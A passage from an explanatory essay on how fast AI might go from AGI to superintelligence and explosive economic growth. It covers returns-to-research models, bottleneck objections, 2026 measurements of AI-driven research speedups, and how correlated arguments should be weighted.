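| Above the threshold | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Improvements become harder to find in every row, so a sceptic has to show more than that. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which the software would be infinitely good. In reality, r would have to fall towards zero as software approached its physical limits, and progress would slow.

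Progress below the threshold could still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that software doubles in one month when AI first automates all AI research, compared with about six months in 2025. They suppose this because the hardware used to train such an AI could then run perhaps millions of copies of it. The speedup would be smaller at first if each copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

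Eth and Davidson think the year of 30-fold progress might resemble recent yearly progress from hardware and software combined, but it would start from AI that could already replace its own developers. So superintelligence could follow AGI within a year even if progress didn't accelerate, provided the gap in capability between them is small enough.

The supply of hardware will probably grow too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, so total computing power grows about 3.75-fold. If all of that hardware runs AI researchers, the equations above no longer lead to a slowdown when r is below 1. Software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of hardware, which is another 3.75-fold a year if r is 0.5 and about 22-fold if r is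 0.7. This calculation ignores every bottleneck, but it shows that when hardware is also growing, r = 1 separates accelerating growth from steady growth, and steady growth can be very fast.

### Estimates of the return to research

Because r compares research with results, it can be estimated while people still do the research. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the relevant workforce's growth of about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They consider this figure especially doubtful. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

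| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in logic | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where Epoch's range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Such estimates leave out techniques applied after the main training run and new abilities that measures of efficiency don't capture. Each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, so they raise the range to about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not.

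The resulting range for r, 0.5 to 2, is centred proportionally on the threshold of 1, since it runs from half the threshold to double it. Eth and Davidson call a software explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware were fixed and nobody intervened, but don't give a probability. Their conclusion depends a good deal on their upward adjustments, which are judgements. If we only halved the 1.4 for image recognition to account for fixed hardware, as they halve their range, r would be 0.7, which is below the threshold.

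In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far such an explosion would go by running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they considered plausible. The three most important inputs are the initial speedup from automating research (2-fold to 32-fold), the starting value of r (0.4 to 3.6), and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). In the model, r declines as software approaches those limits.

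They conclude that, once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of hardware and software combined. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by a given date would therefore halve both probabilities for that date, to about 30% and 10%.

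The distance to the limits is the input with the weakest support. It comes from interviews about how much more efficient than the brain software could become. In a comment on the paper, one author accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also include lower limits, so it would make small explosions more likely too.

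### Davidson's compute model and its successors

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an earlier attempt to model takeoff as a whole, from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. It treats AI's ability as a function of effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In the model, effective compute grows faster during takeoff because investors buy more chips as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software.

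In Davidson's central case, full automation requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. To cover that gap in his best guess of three years, effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year on average. To illustrate how much the size of the gap matters, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half at that pace and a 100-million-fold gap six years, though the real pace would vary. Davidson thought it plausible that the transition would take less than a year, and unlikely that it would take more than ten unless full automation turned out to be very hard to achieve.

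The model is now mainly of historical interest. Later models address more directly whether the feedback loops are strong enough to produce explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of loop. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone.

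Suppose, using invented numbers, that software and chips each improve at a rate proportional to (software)^0.7 × (chips)^0.4. If only software doubles, its improvement per year rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, so its percentage growth slows. Doubling only chips likewise slows their percentage growth. But if both double, each improves 2^1.1, or about 2.1, times as fast, and percentage growth accelerates. Finding that the software loop alone is too weak therefore does not rule out an explosion.

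In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point where its equations give infinite output.

### The same argument for the whole economy

A similar condition determines whether AI could make growth explosive across the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from a standard model in which output Y depends on productivity A and on capital K, which includes AI workers as well as machines:

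Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here, I is investment in research. The exponent β measures how much output grows when capital grows. It is 1 if doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, and lower if land, energy or something else is scarce. The exponent φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much doing more research helps.

If research investment doubles and stays there, productivity eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). So if higher output leads people to double both capital and research, output rises by a factor of 2^(β + λ/φ). When this is more than 2, each round of investment pays for a larger one, and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

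λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates for the US economy to put λ/φ at about 0.32. Growth would then accelerate if β is above 0.68. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5 if β is 1, but by only 1.9 if β is 0.6, in which case growth slows.

The 0.32 is the economy's equivalent of r and is well below most estimates for software. In this model, better ideas alone would not set off an explosion. The argument works only because AI would let investment increase labour as well as machines.

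Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30% a year without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. They estimate that, at 2023 hardware prices, enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the economy would need to save and invest only about 20% of its output to grow at that rate. Rich countries have often saved that much. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and the calculation assumes that AI can replace an average worker in nearly every task.

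They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence because the models are untested on such an economy. The condition on β also concerns whether growth accelerates and gives little indication of how soon it would reach 30%, so people who accept the condition can still expect a long wait.

### Experiments need computing power

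Many objections to the feedback loop concern inputs that better thinking can't replace. One is computing power, which AI researchers need because they test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If computing power already limits research, millions of extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

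Eth and Davidson answer that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could all run experiments of that size. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. A large AI workforce could plan experiments more carefully, find bugs beforehand and stop failing runs early. These are good reasons to think research would continue on fixed hardware, but they don't establish how fast.

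A more worrying possibility is that growing hardware made past discoveries easier. Each new scale of computing may have opened a fresh supply of easy improvements, and at a fixed scale the supply would run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has helped large models more than small ones, and give an extreme version of what this could mean:

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the efficiency of the software and T is the computing power used in training. If both are at 100, ability is 10,000. Better software that raises A to 1,000 leaves ability at 10,000, because only A or T, whichever is smaller, counts in the first term. In this case AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to use them until somebody built more hardware.

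One reply to this objection is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they knew they would soon have more hardware, and that they would look for other kinds if hardware were fixed. The question can't be settled from the historical record because hardware has never stopped growing, and an attempt to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing computing power was inconclusive. The objection is probably the best reason to put r below 1.

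Training time is a weaker obstacle, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish the next run sooner. The largest training runs take months, and an explosion would seem to need many of them in succession. But a 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a 10-fold gain for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all of them together would take three months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would be more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it. This requires efficiency to improve a lot with every run, and r is supposed to measure whether it would.

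### Tasks that resist automation

AI may also become very good at some parts of research and remain poor at others. Suppose that a model depends on two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. If their costs in computing power add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes begin with equal costs and AI makes the second 100 times more efficient, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.98. Further improvement to that process cannot raise this factor above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a time and then stalls.

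The usual reply is that the share of work AI can't do will shrink. People would have more time for the remaining tasks once AI had taken over the rest, and companies would have a strong reason to automate those tasks too. If the remaining share of the cost halved every year, the ceiling would double every year. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. Whether it would spread that quickly depends on facts about AI that can't be learned from the model.

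Some kinds of research may be hard to automate because their results are hard to check. AI systems improve most easily at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster. It is harder to score judgments about which research direction will matter in two years. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, producing an AI that is exceptionally good at mathematics and programming but little better at running a company. They also acknowledge that a narrow system might discover something of general use, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

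Interconnects' essay *Lossy self-improvement* makes a broader case for friction. It accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that adding more agents and computing power to a problem will produce more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. This is plausible, since large human organisations have the same trouble. In the equations above, it means that useful research grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers. If doubling the researchers raises useful research by only 60%, for example, the threshold for r rises from 1 to about 1.5.

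### Adoption outside AI companies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. Inventing a method, building reliable products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually slow. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work. As Genewein and colleagues summarise the position, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

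Recent data give this argument some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

But AI companies can use a new model in their own research before they release it, so the software loop could run at full speed even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore strong evidence against explosive economic growth soon after AGI, but only weak evidence against superintelligence soon after AGI.

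It does have some bearing on the second claim, because revenue pays for hardware. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. At least 20 projects in the United States were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination despite strong incentives to defect.

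### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most general case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs far better evidence than its supporters have offered. His reasons for doubt are that good ideas usually become harder to find, that any process with many necessary parts tends to be held back by the slowest, and that physical limits end every period of rapid growth. He adds that the things AI can easily improve may have only a weak effect on intelligence. In chess and Go, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in playing strength.

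Estimates of r already account for the point about ideas, so a reader who has used one should not lower her probability again for the same reason. Physical limits would prevent a fast takeoff only if they were close to the human level, and Eth and Davidson see no sign that they are. People differ widely in their abilities, and the first AI able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a person uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to improve its efficiency.

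The point about chess also holds for general measures of AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, so equal gains require exponentially more compute. This slows the loop, but it stops acceleration only if each gain doesn't speed up research enough to offset the extra compute needed for the next. That depends on how much each point helps research, which the index doesn't measure.

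Thorstad's demand for evidence is best understood as a claim about the prior. Someone who starts out thinking an explosion has a 1% chance would need far stronger evidence to be persuaded than estimates of r that lie on both sides of the threshold. His argument is much weaker against more modest claims. An explosion that stopped after ten doublings of software would not be sustained in his sense, but it would improve software about a thousandfold.

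### Measurements from 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using their own models heavily enough for people to measure the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research per unit of ability × gain in ability per unit of software efficiency > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch index and put the last quantity at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

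The paper then makes a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, but the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

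At 9%, each point of improvement leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to 0.32 of another, and so on. One extra point from new hardware or new ideas therefore becomes about 2.3 points in the long run, but progress would still slow down without them.

The conclusion changes with the estimate of software progress, which ranges from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If we used 10-fold and kept the other values, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would make the return lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported, for example, that the share of its research computing spent on coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems,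 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The calibration also describes AI that helps people, whereas Eth and Davidson's r describes what would happen after AI had replaced them. A loop can be below the threshold today because people still do much of the work, and pass it later as AI takes over more of that work. If the return to research is 1, full automation would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold.

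Other measurements show how quickly AI is taking over this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company used its own models to make these ratings, and a quarter of the work need not produce a quarter of the progress. In a test of research decisions cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

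The best evidence so far on the speed of progress comes from a METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR's researchers saw scores of unreleased models and interviewed staff between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports their finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people.

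There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's conclusions. The index it used was Anthropic's own and covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful as support. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know by how much.

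The public record doesn't show a doubling. The best score on the Epoch index has stayed close to its earlier trend. Both results could be right, since Epoch's index covers released models from every company and a broader set of tasks. One would also expect the index to stay near its trend if the acceleration were narrow.

If AI made researchers twice as productive but its contribution then stopped growing, progress would be twice as fast for a time, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. To weigh the evidence, let H be the claim that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. The numbers in the table are invented.

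| Evidence | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop is below the threshold in mid-2026, while people still do much of the work | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Progress at Anthropic is nearly twice as fast, mostly because of AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Together these would raise a 50% probability of H to 57%. The rising share of work that Claude leads gets a ratio of 1 because it supports the premise that AI will be able to do AI research, but is almost no evidence about how quickly improvements become harder to find. For the claim that AI will automate AI research within a few years, the same fact might deserve a ratio of 3 or more.

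Evidence about H itself would have to show how the pace of research changes as AI does more of the work. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1.9 to 4 times its old level while its computing power grew no faster than before, it would be much harder to argue that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion. If Claude came to lead most of the research and the pace stayed near 1.9 times its old level, that would be good evidence against an explosion.

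## Arguments that share a hidden assumption

A long list of weak arguments can look like a strong case. AI Impacts' list has eleven arguments for a sudden jump, counting the one about AI speeding up its own development. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, an invented figure. If the arguments are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is about 86, which raises a prior of 5% to 82%. If they overlap moderately, all eleven together are worth less than two independent arguments and raise the prior to only about 10%.

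### Three meanings of "correlated"

People call arguments correlated in three different situations. In the first, two passers-by may both report that the car leaving a robbery was red simply because it was red. This agreement is harmless, and even a naive Bayes calculation allows for it.

But perhaps one of them never saw the car and is repeating what the other said. Their reports then stay linked even after we learn the car's real colour, because if it was blue, both are wrong for the same reason. Treating the reports as separate evidence counts one observation twice. Arguments that circulate among writers cause the same problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of many AI agents, cites work on networks whose members exchange estimates. In these networks, information can return to its source inside someone else's estimate, and treating it as new produces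 overconfidence.

Events can also be correlated. Strict regulation and slow automation are two possible obstacles to explosive growth. If they tend to occur in the same futures, the chance that neither occurs is higher than if they were unrelated. This correlation therefore makes explosive growth more likely, whereas double counting makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

### The effective number of arguments

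To correct for double counting, treat each argument as an imperfect reading of whether the claim is true. Let v be the variance of the error in one reading, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If half the variance in each error comes from a source that affects all the arguments, ρ is 0.5. The average of n readings then has an error variance of

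v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

while the average of k independent readings has an error variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This k is the effective number of arguments, meaning how many independent arguments would carry the same weight. The formula comes from the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain, they were asking how many independent experts would be as good as a given number of dependent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for log odds, so k can serve as an exponent. If n arguments each have the same likelihood ratio, then

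posterior odds = prior odds × ratio^k

The table applies this to eleven arguments with a ratio of 1.5 and a prior of 5%.

| ρ | Effective number | Combined ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 86 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 7% |

A correlation of 0.1, which most people would struggle to notice, halves the effective number and lowers the posterior from 82% to 33%. As n grows, k approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, arguments of this kind, however many there are, would together be worth no more than two independent ones, and the posterior could not exceed 11%. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

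In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, multiplying their evidence as if it were independent worked as well as the correct method when the correlation was 0, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. So gathering more evidence can make a forecast worse if the forecaster ignores the correlation.

The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that all the arguments are equally strong, that every pair has the same correlation, and that this correlation is the same whether the claim is true or false. Real arguments will break all of these assumptions to some extent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when their correlation is 0.3, while the formula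 gives 1.88. When the correlation is 0.6, the exact value is 1.27 and the formula gives 1.36. The formula's values are slightly too high in both cases, but these errors are small compared with our uncertainty about ρ.

Treating all arguments from a common source as one is the opposite mistake. Shao and colleagues told four language models to count each source only once. When the reports from a source were independent, two of the models followed the instruction almost perfectly, and following it moved their answers further from the correct probability.

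### Finding the common factor

It is usually easier to name what two arguments about takeoff have in common than to put a value on ρ, which nobody can look up. A common factor is an unknown quantity that several arguments depend on, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose several arguments suggest that intelligence is simple, and that a jump is more likely if it is. Using invented numbers, say intelligence has a 60% chance of being simple if AGI arrives in a jump and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each argument has a probability of 0.6 if intelligence is simple and 0.2 if it isn't, and nothing else connects the arguments to each other or to a jump. For one argument,

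P(E | jump) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

P(E | no jump) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

and the likelihood ratio is 1.38. The same calculation for several arguments at once gives the correct combined ratios below.

| Number of arguments | Separate ratios multiplied | Correct combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 4.91 | 1.99 |

The combined ratio can never exceed 2, because simplicity is twice as likely with a jump as without one (0.6/0.3). Even someone who became certain that intelligence is simple could only double her odds on a jump. A sixth argument for simplicity would therefore barely change her odds. An argument that simple inventions cause jumps would change them much more, because it would strengthen the link between simplicity and jumps, which limits the effect of all the other arguments.

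### Grouping AI Impacts' list

AI Impacts considers the arguments from human evolution and brain size similar enough to combine. It also calls the comparison of training and running costs a variant of the argument from cheap copying, and the argument from competition with humans a variant of the one about thresholds. These groupings reduce the eleven arguments to eight.

Several of the eight arguments are still linked. The case for one simple algorithm rests partly on how quickly evolution found intelligence, which is close to the argument from human evolution. It also rests partly on the idea that skill at Go might carry over to other tasks, which AlphaZero's success at several games would support too. The argument from brain size works only if the chance to use extra hardware appears suddenly, which might happen when somebody discovers that simple algorithm. The argument that AGI will start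 at a high level is harder to place, but one version is that AGI needs so few insights that a partial AGI would quickly become a complete one.

This suggests the following groups. The pairs are AI Impacts' own, but the wider grouping is a judgement that others could make differently.

| Common factor | Arguments that depend on it |
|---|---|
| How simple intelligence is | Human evolution, brain size, one simple algorithm, AlphaZero, starting high |
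| Whether AI must replace people all at once | Thresholds, competition with humans, uneven skills |
| Whether some other jump comes first | Cheap copying, training against running costs |
| How strongly AI research feeds back on itself | AI speeding up its own development |

Copying can amplify a jump but hardly start one, so the two arguments about copying have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that a jump will happen. They should change only our estimate of its size. The feedback argument does not count as an argument for a jump either, because it leads to a steep climb that AI Impacts says would not strictly be a discontinuity. The eight remaining arguments fall into two groups and would support each other much less than a list of them suggests.

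### Replies that rely on the same survey

The replies on AI Impacts' list overlap as well. Six of the eleven rely at least partly on the observation that jumps have been rare: those about one simple algorithm, cheap copying, training costs, starting high, thresholds and uneven skills. The reply about feedback uses another base rate, that feedback loops are common and seldom come to dominate. AI Impacts has a reply to every argument, but many of them would need revising together if its survey of past technologies had missed something.

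The prior comes from that survey too. How far an error in the survey would spread depends on which jumps it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it covered 1,000 technologies, 100 of which were unusually simple, and found 30 jumps, including 3 among the simple ones. The base rate is then 3% for both simple technologies and technologies in general, so the simplicity of intelligence would be no reason to expect a jump. Now suppose somebody finds 60 jumps that the survey missed.

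| | Base rate | Rate among simple technologies | Likelihood ratio for simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| 60 more jumps, 6 among simple technologies | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 60 more jumps, 40 among simple technologies | 9% | 43% | 7.6 |

If the missing jumps were spread evenly, the prior triples but the reply still holds, so raising the strength of the argument as well would be double counting. If most of them were among simple technologies, the prior still triples but the reply fails, so the probability of a jump in a technology known to be simple rises from 3% to 43%.

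### Erdil and Besiroglu's obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu have published the fullest attempt to weigh the arguments about explosive growth while allowing for links between them. They consider three arguments in favour, two of which come from their growth models. The first is that AI workers would let output be used to produce more labour and more ideas. The second is that cheap AI workers could multiply fast enough to cause explosive growth even without new ideas. The third, which they consider the least robust, is that automating most tasks within a few years would raise output so much that growth would pass 30% a year, at least for a time.

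All three arguments depend on AI being able to substitute for human labour and on investment being able to increase its supply. The conclusion is conditional on AI that can do most or all economic tasks, so it already grants most of this assumption. A reader who wants an unconditional probability should multiply the conditional one by the chance of such AI once, rather than discount each argument separately.

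They weigh these arguments against nine possible obstacles and rate how likely each obstacle is to prevent explosive growth. The possible ratings are exceptionally unlikely (below 1%), very unlikely (1% to 10%), unlikely (10% to 33%), about as likely as not (33% to 66%), likely (66% to 90%), very likely (90% to 99%) and virtually certain (above 99%).

| Obstacle | One of their considerations | Judgement |
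|---|---|---|
| Regulation | From the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to stop industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving, but people smuggled both out | Unlikely |
| Scarce inputs such as land and energy | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, and built-up land about 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Delays longer than 30 to 40 years seem implausible | Unlikely |
| Unreliable or misaligned AI | People might have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps 25% | Unlikely |
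| Growth that statistics fail to show | Past errors in output figures have not leaned consistently one way | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could still make growth explosive | Very unlikely |
| A preference for human-made goods | This probably covers only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| The record of past technologies | None of them let investment multiply labour | Very unlikely |
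| Physical limits | The economy is still very far from them | Very unlikely |

Some of these judgements rest on explicit numbers. On scarce inputs, Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth sped up about 30-fold after farming began, before slowing population growth became a bottleneck. If bottlenecks arrive at that rate, there is a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this estimate because land, energy and capital all seem to leave enough room for that speedup. On slow automation, a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year, compared with about 30% if it took 35 years.

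### What the obstacles have in common

Erdil and Besiroglu warn against treating these obstacles as independent, and name two common factors. One is how easily the output of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and substitution gets easier as σ rises. Suppose people keep a share f of tasks and AI does the rest almost without limit. In their model, with people free to move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

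(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

With f at 25%, output rises 8-fold if σ is 1/3 and about 100-fold if σ is 0.7. Spread over ten years, the first is growth of 23% a year, which is below the 30% threshold, and the second is 59% a year, which is far above it. Estimates of σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, range from 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider 1/3 pessimistic.

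The same σ applies whatever the reason people keep the tasks. Regulators might reserve them for people, AI might be too unreliable to do them unsupervised, or customers might prefer a human. The lower σ is, the more serious each of these obstacles becomes. An argument that σ is low should therefore raise our probability that several obstacles are serious, but we should count it as one argument, not as a separate argument for each obstacle.

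The other common factor, which they consider the most plausible source of correlation, is how much a large number of highly capable AI systems could achieve by working together on a problem for a long time. If these systems can solve most problems, they will find ways around a shortage of land as well as slow research. If they are less useful than expected, investors will have less reason to automate quickly, and governments will find AI easier to restrict because they would be giving up less.

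Erdil and Besiroglu express the point with a formula. If A₁ to Aₙ are the obstacles, the chance that at least one prevents explosive growth is

1 − P(not A₁) × P(not A₂ | not A₁) × P(not A₃ | not A₁ and not A₂) × …

When obstacles tend to occur together, the absence of the earlier ones makes the next one less likely. Each conditional probability in the product is then higher than the matching unconditional probability (P(not A₂), P(not A₃) and so on), so the chance of at least one obstacle is lower than if they were independent.

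They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary on their research group's website, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". These odds are a judgement and don't follow from the verbal ratings. If the obstacles were independent, the chance that none of the nine blocks explosive growth would be 57% with every rating at the bottom of its range and 9% with every rating at the top. Even odds would therefore require the obstacles to be strongly correlated if the ratings are at the top of their ranges, but would require no correlation if they are at the bottom.

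### The same obstacles with and without a link

An illustration with invented numbers, which are not Erdil and Besiroglu's, shows how much a common factor can matter. Give each of the five "unlikely" obstacles a probability of 20% and each of the four "very unlikely" ones 5%. If they are independent, the chance that none occurs is

0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 27%

Suppose AI systems are either poor at getting around bottlenecks (the bad state) or good at it (the good state). Within each state, the obstacles are independent.

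| | Bad state | Good state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state | 30% | 70% | |
| Each "unlikely" obstacle | 55% | 5% | 20% |
| Each "very unlikely" obstacle | 14.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of no obstacle | 1% | 74% | 52% |

Each obstacle is as likely as before, and the expected number of obstacles is still 1.2. But the obstacles now cluster in the bad state, where one would be enough to prevent explosive growth and the rest make no further difference. The chance that there is no obstacle at all therefore rises from 27% to 52%.

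The common factor also means that news about one obstacle should change our estimates of the others. If regulation turns out not to block explosive growth, the probability of the bad state falls from 30% to 17%, and the probability of each other "unlikely" obstacle falls from 20% to 13%. If regulation does block it, the probability of the bad state rises to 83% and that of each other obstacle to about 46%. Someone who treats the obstacles as independent would leave the others at 20% in both cases.

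Correlation between the obstacles can raise the chance of escaping all of them only up to the chance of escaping the most probable one, which here is 80%. So if a critic thinks one obstacle has a 70% chance of preventing explosive growth, that critic's probability of explosive growth can be at most 30%, however strongly the obstacles are correlated.

### Arguments that somebody went looking for

Even independent arguments can mislead, because people choose which ones to collect. Suppose 20 considerations bear on whether AI capabilities will jump. In this invented example, each has a 0.6 probability of pointing towards a jump if one is coming and a 0.4 probability if not. Those that point towards a jump therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and those that point away have a ratio of 1/1.5. Someone who wants reasons to expect a jump goes through all 20 and writes down only the 11 that point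 towards one.

A reader who sees only the list will calculate a ratio of 86 and raise a 5% prior to 82%. But the nine missing considerations cancel nine of the eleven arguments on the list, so the correct ratio is 1.5², or 2.25, and the posterior is 11%. No value of ρ would correct this error, because the arguments really are independent. The reader needs to know how the collector found them.

AI Impacts' list is selected in this sense, because its purpose was to collect reasons to expect a jump. It includes a reply to each reason, but has no separate entry for Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. The list's length therefore mostly reflects how hard people looked. If we would expect better arguments to exist when a jump is coming, a long search that found only weak ones might even count against a jump.

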